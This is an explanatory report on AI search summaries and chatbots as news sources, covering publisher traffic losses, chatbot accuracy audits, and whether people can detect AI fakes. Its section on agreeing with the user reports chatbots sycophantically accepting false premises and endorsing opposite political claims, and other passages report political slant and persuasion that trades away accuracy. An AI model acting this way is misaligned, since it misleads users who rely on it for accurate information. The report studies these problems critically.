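Suppose the 75-year-old woman types "does my sleeping pill make people over seventy fall more often". The system turns her question into one or more searches of an index, a stored copy of much of the web, and picks out the passages closest to the question. One might come from the health reporter's article, another from the drug regulator and a third from a patients' forum. The system passes the question and the passages to a large language model (LLM), a type of generative AI that produces text, and the model writes a reply based on them. The system then adds links to some of the pages. A chatbot can also skip the search and reply from what the model learned in training, in which case the answer may have no links.

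Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that the median AI Overview in March 2025 was 67 words long and that 88% cited at least three sources. Google produced an overview for only 8% of searches with one or two words but for 53% of those with ten or more, so a long question like the woman's had a good chance of getting one. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), Google mostly withholds the summaries from searches about breaking news and shows links to original reports instead. A newspaper's health and explanatory articles are therefore more exposed to AI summaries than its breaking news reports.

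Search engines copied publishers' text long before they used AI to answer questions, because they cannot search a page without storing it. They showed a headline and a line or two, and readers had to click for the rest. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, call this relationship symbiotic because publishers needed visitors and search engines needed pages worth finding. Visits could bring publishers advertising money and subscriptions. Now a search engine can use the same stored copy to answer the question itself. A newspaper still pays to produce and check the article, but Google can distribute the article's findings without sending the newspaper a reader.

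### An experiment that hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen measured how many visits websites lose to the summaries. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed an extension that randomly assigned them to one of three groups and recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

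The researchers released their first results in April and revised them in June. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the revised headline figures, and PPC Land reports the numbers behind them.

| Measure | April version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Searches analysed | 70,132 | 68,089 |
| Share of searches that trigger a summary | 42% | 41% |
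| Clicks to outside websites per such search, summary shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Clicks to outside websites per such search, summary hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Reduction in clicks | 38% | 39.8% |
| Zero-click searches, summary shown | 72% | 73% |
| Zero-click searches, summary hidden | 54% | 54% |
| Relative increase in zero-click searches | 33% | 34.5% |

A zero-click search ends without a visit to any outside website. More than half of the searches ended this way even without a summary, so Google was already keeping many users on its own pages. The click counts exclude advertisements but include clicks on links inside the summaries. Agarwal and Sen estimate that these links received about 8% of all clicks, and they replaced only a small part of the lost traffic.

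When a search triggered no summary, the two groups saw the same page and clicked at nearly the same rate (0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search in the April version), which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. For those searches, clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, and the first ordinary result lost the most. Summaries lower down made no measurable difference, but position may not be the reason, because Google chooses it and may place summaries lower for different kinds of searches.

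At the end of the study, people with the summaries and people without them gave Google almost identical scores for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. More than 95% of participants in these two groups had noticed no change to their results or were unsure. The similar scores cast doubt on the claim that users get a much better service in exchange for the visits publishers lose. But the survey asked about Google in general, and someone who saves ten seconds on a few searches a day may not rate Google higher two weeks later.

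Clicks on ads did not change measurably either, although the experiment could have missed a small effect. In Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI Overviews*, Reid, Google's head of search, likewise calls ad revenue with AI Overviews "relatively stable". The evidence so far suggests that publishers lose visits while Google keeps its income from the same searches.

People sent to AI Mode clicked even less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.52 in the control group, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. Many left the study or installed other software to get around AI Mode, and those who stayed were much less satisfied than the control group. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat this result as exploratory. People who choose AI Mode may behave differently from those who were sent to it.

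### What the lost visits are worth

The April figures give a simple estimate of the traffic lost:

visits lost = searches × share with a summary × clicks lost per summary

Out of 1,000 searches, 420 trigger a summary, and each of those leads to 0.61 − 0.38 = 0.23 fewer clicks on average, or about 97 lost visits in total. Without summaries, the 1,000 searches would have produced about 622 visits, so the loss is about 16%. With the June figures, the loss is slightly more than 100 visits.

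The experiment did not measure income, so the income per visit used here is invented. Suppose each visit earns a newspaper two cents from advertising, and one visitor in 10,000 takes out a $100 subscription, adding an average of one cent per visit. The 97 lost visits would then have been worth $2.91. A newspaper that would otherwise get 10 million visits a year from Google would lose 1.6 million of them and $48,000, or three-fifths of the $80,000 cost of the reporter who covers the town council. If every search that led to the site triggered a summary, the newspaper would lose about 4 million visits and $120,000, which would pay for one and a half reporters.

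The experiment counted clicks to all kinds of websites, and actual losses will vary a good deal from site to site. In the June version, the clearest effect was on searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. Searches for a particular website showed no clear effect, so a newspaper whose readers type its name into Google is probably safer than one that people find by searching for an answer to a health question.

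### Pew's evidence and Google's reply

Pew had found a similar pattern a year earlier by tracking the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% for pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after a page with a summary (26%) than after one without (16%).

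Pew did not randomly assign summaries to searches. Someone who asks when the next full moon is might not click on anything, with or without a summary. Pew also identified which searches produced summaries by rerunning them in April, when the results may have differed from what participants saw. PPC Land reports that Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

Agarwal and Sen's data show how much the choice of searches matters. Among people whose summaries were hidden, searches that would have triggered one averaged 0.61 clicks, and other searches averaged 0.66. Among people who saw summaries, the figures were 0.38 and 0.63. Searches that trigger summaries thus attract slightly fewer clicks anyway, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap between the two kinds of search when summaries are shown. The mix of searches may have been different in 2025, but Pew's basic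 finding holds up well.

Google gave its fullest reply in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025). Reid wrote that total clicks from Google to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, because people were searching more and asking longer questions. She also wrote that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits from which people don't quickly return to the search page. She gave no figures for either claim.

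The June version of the experiment tested the second claim. If the summaries mainly prevented pointless visits, the remaining visits should have been longer and more engaged. But people who saw summaries were about as likely as the others to press the back button or leave a site within ten seconds, and they spent about as long on the sites they visited.

The claim about volume is harder to test. People who saw summaries made about 98 searches in two weeks, five more than those who didn't, with a margin of error of about 17. The experiment could therefore have missed a noticeable increase in searching. But any extra searching did not make up for the lost clicks. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it made about 16 visits to outside sites over the two weeks, compared with about 24 for those who didn't.

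Two weeks may be too short for people to start asking Google questions they would not have asked before. If millions have done so since 2024, total clicks could be stable even though each search leads to fewer clicks. Reid also acknowledged that some sites were losing traffic while people moved to forums, videos and podcasts. Stable total traffic would be little help to a newspaper losing readers to those sources.

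### What publishers report

Publishers' own figures vary widely. The owner of the Daily Mail told Britain's competition authority that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%, while 19 members of the trade group Digital Content Next reported falls in Google traffic of between 1% and 25% in May and June 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). The 89% figure is a worst case, and a publisher arguing for regulation has a reason to choose it. *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026) reports another large loss, this one at a digital media company.

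Chartbeat, a company that measures website audiences, has broader data. It found that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States (Reuters Institute, *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report*, 2026). Chartbeat later found a 40% fall between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steep as in the previous year (Abu-Fadel, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*, 2026). These losses are large, but Axios's Jim VandeHei overstates them when he writes that Google has "basically stopped sending people to websites" (*Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*, 2026).

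AI Overviews probably do not account for the whole decline. The experiment implies a loss of about 16% across all searches. For the summaries alone to cut traffic by 40% in one year, Google would have had to go from showing them on no searches to showing them on nearly all, but Pew had already found them on 18% of searches in March 2025. The summaries may reduce visits to news sites by more than the average. But AI Mode, chatbots and changes in how Google ranks pages could also have reduced visits to publishers. The share of people who say they are very or extremely interested in news has also dropped by 13 percentage points since 2021, across the countries the Reuters Institute surveys.

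Wikipedia appears to have lost much less. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports an estimate that the summaries reduced Wikipedia's search referrals by about 5%.

### Who gets news from chatbots?

The *Digital News Report 2026* found that 10% of people use a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call it their main source. Use has not grown in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. It is highest in the youngest age group, at 17%, compared with 5% in the oldest.

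People who use chatbots for news tend to follow it closely. About 38% of them are what the Reuters Institute calls "news lovers", compared with 22% of everyone surveyed. News lovers are the readers most likely to pay for a subscription, so publishers could lose more than the small number of chatbot users suggests. But they may use chatbots in addition to their usual sources. The most popular use is asking follow-up questions, which readers can't do with a printed article.

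Only 20% of the public trust news from chatbots, with the share at 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. Using a chatbot may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations or show whether the answers are trustworthy.

The report found that across 27 countries, 4% of respondents said they "always or often" click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search and 17% for social media. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, including the large majority who never use a chatbot for news, although PPC Land described it as a share of chatbot users. Among people who do use chatbots for news, the figure is 42%, close to the 44% for search and above the 36% for social media. The two chatbot figures are consistent because 9% of respondents in those countries use chatbots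 for news, and 42% of 9% is about 4%.

By this measure, chatbot users are no less willing to visit a news site than people who search for news. But the measure relies on self-reports, and people may overestimate how often they check sources. Pew recorded what people actually did and found that they very rarely clicked the links in Google's summaries.

### How publishers are responding

Publishers expect their search traffic to fall by another 43% over the next three years, and many are trying to rely on it less. They are investing in newsletters, events and subscriptions, which let them reach readers without Google. This approach suits organisations that already have loyal readers. In the 20 countries where the Reuters Institute tracks payment for online news, 17% of people pay, the same as a year ago. New subscribers also have to discover a publication first, and the institute expects growth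 to become harder as fewer people visit news sites.

Some publishers are trying to appear in AI answers more often, a practice known as generative engine optimization. Axios, for example, tests questions that readers might ask and records how often its articles appear in the answers. Nobody yet has a reliable method. The same question can produce different answers and sources, and the sites that AI tools cite most often keep changing. Ezra Eeman of the publishers' association WAN-IFRA argues that frequent citations could strengthen a publisher's position in commercial negotiations even if few readers click.

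Other publishers block the crawlers, the software that AI companies use to copy web pages. By late 2023, 48% of major news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawler. A publisher that blocks the crawlers used to find sources for answers is also less likely to be cited. Eeman suggests protecting the most valuable journalism and leaving the rest open. Blocking gives a single publisher little power, since the AI system can often take the same facts from a competitor.

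Licensing offers a more direct source of income. Google says about 400 publishers take part in its News AI licensing pilot, including The Washington Post, CNN, Axios and the Financial Times. The Information and Digiday have reported that Google is also testing payments for content used in AI Overviews and AI Mode. A licence fee could replace some of the advertising money that publishers lose when readers don't visit their sites. It would not replace the chance to win a subscriber or learn what readers want. Agarwal and Sen also warn that it could leave publishers heavily dependent on Google for income. Changes to Facebook's ranking have already hurt some news organisations that relied on it for readers.

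Small publishers are the most likely to miss out. Even if all 400 members of the pilot were American newspapers, they would make up only about 7% of the 5,400 that remain. Agarwal and Sen expect large publishers to negotiate deals that small ones cannot, which would concentrate money and visibility among organisations that already have plenty of both. Eeman sees one advantage for small outlets, because AI systems may cite them for information that few others can supply, especially about local matters. A town paper, for example, may be the only source on its council's contracts. But few people outside the town search for that information, so Google would lose little by leaving it out, which gives the paper little bargaining power.

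## Are people better informed when they ask a chatbot?

Losing visits to publishers' sites might be acceptable if readers ended up knowing more. That requires chatbots to give correct answers and readers to learn from them. Chatbots can also change people's opinions on the subjects they explain, so this effect matters as well as their accuracy.

### The public broadcasters' audit

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of chatbots' accuracy with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity. Journalists at the broadcasters then graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from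 fact, and any slant the assistant had added.

The journalists found a significant issue in 45% of the answers and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common fault, with significant issues in 31% of answers. Some answers cited a page that didn't support the claim, and others gave no source. Inaccuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers and missing context in 14%. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical programme as fact and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

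Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The rates for the other three assistants were between 30% and 37%, or about 34% combined. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, where the toll kept changing.

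An answer with correct facts but a bad link could count as having a significant issue. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want AI companies to credit and link to them more prominently. They asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible, which probably made sourcing harder than for an ordinary question.

The 45% figure describes products from mid-2025, which were already improving. The share of BBC-graded answers with a significant issue had fallen to 37%, from 51% in an earlier round. The EBU was still quoting the study's figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so no later round seems to have replaced it.

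### Tests of newer models

Newer models do well on narrow questions about the news. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six models on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in six languages (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Each question had five options and was about a detail from one article, such as the city hosting peace talks. Four of the six models answered more than 90% correctly, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 95.6%. Earlier systems scored roughly 70–80% on comparable tests.

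When the researchers removed the multiple-choice options from one day's questions, so that the models had to write their own answers, accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points for the best systems and by 16 to 17 points on average. Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. The models understood Hindi, but their searches often returned English pages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) gives the example of a question about the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors. A BBC Hindi article put it at 7%, but one model found an English-language industry site and answered 10%. More than 70% of all the errors came from finding no useful page or the wrong one.

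Questions about how to vote are harder because the rules differ between US states, often between counties, and change from one election to the next (ISD, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Before the November 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good collected 151,872 answers from seven AI services (Gardner, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 2026). In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting procedures were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's reporting, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to the same summary.

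The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT included a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) traced many of the errors to websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated.

British fact-checkers at Full Fact were less critical. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, they asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims about sensitive subjects such as asylum. But the chatbots sometimes presented old figures as current, or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied across the UK.

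### Why the rankings disagree

No chatbot is consistently the most accurate. In May 2026 the company Forum AI published its own benchmark, covering 12,542 answers from four chatbots. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. Its ranking of the four chatbots is almost the reverse of the ranking from the BBC questions.

| Chatbot | Wrong choices on same-day BBC news (Suzgun and colleagues) | Answers with at least one factual error (Forum AI) |
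|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15% | 9% |
| Gemini | 4–6% | 25% |
| Claude | 10% | 41% |
| Grok | 5% | 43% |

This may be partly because the model versions differed. Suzgun and colleagues tested GPT-5, while Forum AI's examples include the later GPT-5.5. The BBC also tries to stop AI companies from copying its articles without permission, so a chatbot whose developer complies is at a disadvantage on questions about BBC stories. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude in none.

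The length of the answers could matter even more. Suppose each factual claim in an answer is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. An answer with *n* claims then contains at least one error with probability

1 − *p*ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being correct, an answer with five claims has a 10% chance of containing an error, and an answer with twenty claims has a 33% chance. When graders count answers that contain errors, a chatbot that gives longer answers can therefore look much less reliable than one with the same accuracy per claim. Readers of longer answers see more errors on average, but they also see more correct facts.

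Forum AI used AI judges, which it adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. The remaining 14% disagreement is large compared with the measured error rate of 9%.

### Are newspapers and search results more accurate?

The broadcasters did not grade human journalism by the same rules, so their 45% cannot be compared with a figure for newspapers. A fair test would give reporters the same questions and sources, then have graders mark both sets of answers without knowing which came from a chatbot. Many newspaper articles would probably lose marks for missing context. But newspapers have the advantage of being able to print corrections. After NPR showed Microsoft some false answers, Microsoft's search engine stopped generating AI summaries for those questions, but that does not correct what people had already read.

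In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. Half of the questions were neutral, and half assumed that the story was true. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), six chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots left a falsehood entirely unchallenged less often than search results did, even though NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically.

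The AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. So compared with reading a page of links, a reader may do better by asking a chatbot but worse by relying on an automatic summary. Google said the questions were rare and unrepresentative, which is fair, since few people search for obscure propaganda.

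NewsGuard (2025) has also tracked chatbots over time, and its results show no steady improvement. The chatbots repeated false claims on controversial news topics 18% of the time in 2024 and 35% a year later. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate above 28% in January 2026. Each chatbot was tested on only ten false claims in that round, so the choice of claims could easily change the average.

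### What people learn

A correct answer informs people only if they understand and remember it. In experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute, people who researched political issues with a chatbot became better at telling true claims from false ones, and they improved about as much as people who searched the web themselves.

These results are good evidence against the fear that chatbots leave ordinary users misinformed about politics, but they also show that chatbots did no better than search. The experiments measured whether people could recognise true claims, not whether they could explain an issue, remember it months later or say where the facts came from. Participants were also told to look something up, so they may have paid more attention than someone asking a question while cooking dinner.

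A chatbot also tells people only about what they ask. A newspaper reader who turns to the health page may notice a story about the council's contracts on the way, but someone who asks a chatbot about her sleeping pill will not hear about the contracts, even if the answer is perfect. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, worry that readers will lose the chance to stumble on neighbouring information. Such discoveries do seem to matter, since people who left Facebook in the experiments knew less about the news.

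### Do fluent answers replace judgment?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that chatbots harm knowledge even when they are right. A search engine returns several documents, and the user has to decide which to believe. A chatbot removes that step by merging sources into one fluent answer. They call the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which people rely on how plausible a text sounds instead of checking whether it is true, "producing the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

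Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a language model as taking a random walk through a network of words, where each step depends on which words tend to follow the ones before it. They say that nothing in this process distinguishes a true continuation from a false one, whereas people test their beliefs against the world and against other people. They think that larger models and added search tools make the output more convincing without giving the system more knowledge.

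The results from February 2026 count against that last claim. The questions were about events after the models' training ended, so the models could not have learned the answers in advance. Without web search, accuracy was 51–61%, well above the 20% expected from guessing, and with search it rose to 89–97%. When the models found the right article, they almost always took the right answer from it. A system that only produced plausible text would not improve this much when given evidence.

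Whether a chatbot "knows" anything depends on which theory of knowledge one uses. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, draws on Goldman's earlier work to argue that an AI system need not understand truth as long as it reliably tracks it. By that standard, a chatbot's error rate matters more than how it produces its answers.

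The evidence about users is more mixed, but people do seem to skip checking the answers. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the sources. BBC research found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, including almost half of those under 35.

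Users still trust an AI answer more when they trust the source it cites. In an Ipsos survey of 1,000 British people for a publishers' trade body, more than 90% trusted an AI answer if they completely trusted its source, compared with about 10% if they completely distrusted it. In *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, Reeves (2026) takes this as proof that publishers' names are valuable to AI companies. The influence of these names also makes sourcing errors more serious. When a chatbot attributes a claim to a newspaper that never made it, the reader sees a sign of quality although nobody at the newspaper has checked the claim. The newspaper may also lose trust because of the error, since 42% of British adults say they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

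But Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare chatbot users with people who search unusually carefully. Even in the experiment that hid Google's summaries, more than half of searches ended without a visit to an outside site. Most people were not comparing sources before AI answers arrived, and the 75-year-old woman already relied on what other people told her. If the AI Security Institute's findings hold more widely, people lose little factual knowledge by skipping the search. They may still lose practice at comparing sources, which a quiz on political facts would not measure.

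### Agreeing with the user

Readers most need judgment when a question contains a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in some of their American questions, as a user might when misremembering a story. Four leading models scored between 19% and 70% on these questions, compared with 88–96% on ordinary ones. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. If the woman asks why the regulator banned her sleeping pill, when it only added a warning, the chatbot may explain a ban that never happened.

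The chatbots in NPR's test handled false premises much better. All of them rejected the suggestion that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. One likely reason is that journalists had already reported on that story, whereas nobody publishes a correction when a single user gets a detail wrong.

Accepting a false premise is related to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users by agreeing with them. Sycophancy arises partly from training, in which developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. People often prefer to hear that they are right. Engagement-based ranking has a similar weakness.

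In one example, Forum AI asked chatbots about two opposite statements, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. Claude and Gemini discussed each statement without endorsing it, Grok took the conservative side both times, and ChatGPT agreed with both statements. Two people who disagree could therefore both become more confident after asking the same chatbot, though one pair of prompts cannot show how often a chatbot will agree with both sides.

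Users can reduce the risk by asking neutral questions. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, also recommends telling the chatbot to look at the evidence again, and told NPR that the second answer is usually better.

### Changing people's minds

Chatbots can also be designed to persuade people. Suzgun and colleagues cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) in which conversations with AI shifted people's political attitudes. The AI persuaded mainly by giving people a lot of information, and methods that made it more persuasive systematically made it less accurate. A model that makes many claims for one side of an argument may run out of true ones. People who talk to it could pick up both true and false claims without being able to tell them apart.

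The same ability can correct false beliefs. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. A chatbot may be well suited to this because it can respond to the specific evidence a believer finds convincing, while an article has to address all its readers at once.

In both cases the researchers decided what the model would argue for. Someone who asks a chatbot when the polls close is not usually talking to a model set up that way, so these experiments are better evidence of what an operator could do with a chatbot than of what ordinary use does. Still, ordinary chatbots sometimes give political advice. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots recommended candidates before the midterms. According to Bot Mutiny, four of the five chatbots NPR tested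 gave it lists of candidates to vote for.

### Political slant

Almost a quarter of the answers in Forum AI's benchmark failed its neutrality test. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times. Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. On election questions, all of Claude's slanted answers leaned left, while 76% of Grok's leaned right.

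These ratios compare left-leaning failures with right-leaning ones but don't show how common either was. A chatbot with 16 left-leaning answers and one right-leaning answer in 1,000 would have the same ratio as one with 160 and ten. The results also depend on where Forum AI's experts placed the neutral point, although the panel included people from both parties. A left lean in ordinary American political terms is fairly credible because three chatbots from different companies all showed it. An audit of answers cannot show how far this lean moves anyone's opinion. OpenAI says in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral.

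A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The same pattern held for other countries with little media freedom, probably because models learn from what those countries' media publish.

### A few companies answering a billion people

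OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, a larger audience than any newspaper has ever had. A change to one model can alter the answers that all of these users receive.

Errors are harder to notice when everyone relies on one source. Suppose two newspapers each get a kind of fact wrong 5% of the time, independently of each other. Both will be wrong in only 1 case in 400, so when one is wrong, someone who reads both will usually notice that they disagree. If everyone instead asks one chatbot with the same error rate, they will all be wrong together in 1 case in 20, with no other answer to compare. Qadri and colleagues add that responsibility is harder to assign. An encyclopedia entry has an author whom critics can name and answer, while a chatbot's reply blends many sources and can hide disagreements between them.

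More hopefully, a shared source could narrow disputes over facts if it is accurate enough. Williams similarly argues that language models return influence to experts. The evidence supports this hope for some claims. Chatbots from rival companies, including Grok, agreed about who had shelled the monastery, and the chatbots that Full Fact tested all avoided the main falsehoods about asylum and voter ID.

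But people use different chatbots, and Suzgun and colleagues found that different models relied on noticeably different sets of websites to answer questions about the same events. If conservatives come to prefer Grok and liberals prefer Claude, the choice of chatbot could divide people much as the choice of newspaper does. A chatbot could also divide its own users if it flatters each of them by agreeing with their views.

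Whether chatbots agree also depends on what journalists have published. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are wrong more often where reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are common. Chatbots can agree about a shelled monastery because reporters and fact-checkers established what happened to it. They have much less to draw on when asked about a town council whose meetings no reporter attends.

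## Can people still tell what is authentic?

Readers, reporters and chatbots all depend on records such as photographs, recordings and published articles. Generative AI can now imitate any of these cheaply, so people may believe a fake or dismiss a genuine record as fake. The volume of machine-made material may also make good work harder to find, even if none of it deceives anyone.

Efforts to stop people believing fakes can also make them reject genuine material. General scepticism helps only people who can tell which material is likely to be fake. Suppose a voter sees 100 video clips, ten of them fake, and cannot tell which. If she believes them all, she is wrong about ten. If she becomes suspicious and rejects half of them at random, she is wrong about 50, made up of about 45 genuine clips she rejects and five fakes she still believes.

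### How well people spot fakes

Most people do little better than chance when they judge whether a text was written by AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged AI-written self-descriptions with 50–52% accuracy. In another experiment, readers identified AI poetry only 46.6% of the time and rated it above human poetry for rhythm and beauty. Training raised accuracy to only about 55%, even on text from GPT-3, a model from 2020.

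*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of text and images, and 17 of them gave no confidence that people could beat chance. In one study, people who were warned that they might be talking to a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who had no warning, but people seldom get such warnings outside a laboratory.

Voices are hard to judge too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. In another, people who had chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes thought its text was written by a human 77% of the time. These figures show how often people accept fakes, but a test also needs to measure how often they recognise genuine material. Someone who calls everything genuine will accept every fake, but is no worse at telling the two apart than someone who guesses.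 The report adds that fakes combining video, sound and text seem easier to detect than text or sound alone.

*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) describes people's recent results at spotting such images as only slightly better than random guessing. It suggests that people overrate their skill because they remember the fakes they caught and never learn about the ones that fooled them. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which is about synthetic evidence in court, cites a large study across several countries in which people often did no better than chance at recognizing AI-generated images, audio or text.

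People who use language models for their own writing every day do much better. They identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and can point to the phrases that gave it away. An editor with this experience may therefore notice AI-written text that most subscribers miss. These tests may also understate people's ability, because they remove clues that people normally have, such as who posted a video and whether other witnesses describe the same event. But image generators have improved quickly, so results from even a year or two ago probably overstate how well people can identify AI-generated images now.

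### Elections in 2024 and 2026

*'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024), published in December by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, explains why AI did not define the 2024 US election campaign. Many people had expected AI fakes to disrupt the election. Early that year, New Hampshire voters received automated calls imitating President Joe Biden's voice. Days later, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in such calls. Sixteen states also passed laws on AI.

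Campaigns spent far more on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads in May, with spending of about $20 million, and at least 164 by early September, with spending of just under $80 million. Pro-Republican sponsors ran 80% of the ads and pro-Democratic sponsors ran 11%. In October, Rogelberg (*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026) reported a total of $137 million. After the election, Deck (*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026) reported $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024.

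Some of that growth may reflect better counting. The Wesleyan Media Project identified AI ads through disclaimers, press reports and its own staff's observations, and says it certainly missed some. It found no AI disclaimer on 69% of the ads it identified. No federal law requires one, but FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that at least 29 states prohibit or restrict AI in campaign ads.

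Some AI-made ads are not meant to pass as real. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes one, viewed millions of times, in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Few viewers can have taken this for a real recording, but like a political cartoon, it can still leave a false impression of his positions.

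*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes Talarico, who won his race, as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. A deepfake shows someone doing or saying something they never did or said. His victory is weak evidence that the AI-generated ads had no effect, because Republicans, who paid for most of them, lost heavily at every level, and nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the ads. The midterms do count against the strongest prediction, that fakes that are cheap to make would overwhelm everything else voters knew.

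### When the record is real

Experts also fear that voters will start doubting what is real, according to Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. A politician can exploit that doubt by calling genuine evidence fake. Researchers call the resulting gain the liar's dividend:

liar's dividend = support after a false claim of fakery − support after silence or an apology

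*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing true reports of scandal as misinformation. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, followed by responses that the researchers had written for the politician. Some responses stressed that nobody can know what to believe any more, while others called on supporters to rally against the politician's opponents. Both kinds raised support among voters of different parties. Williamson, summarising the result in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, writes that a politician who lied kept more support than one who apologised or stayed silent.

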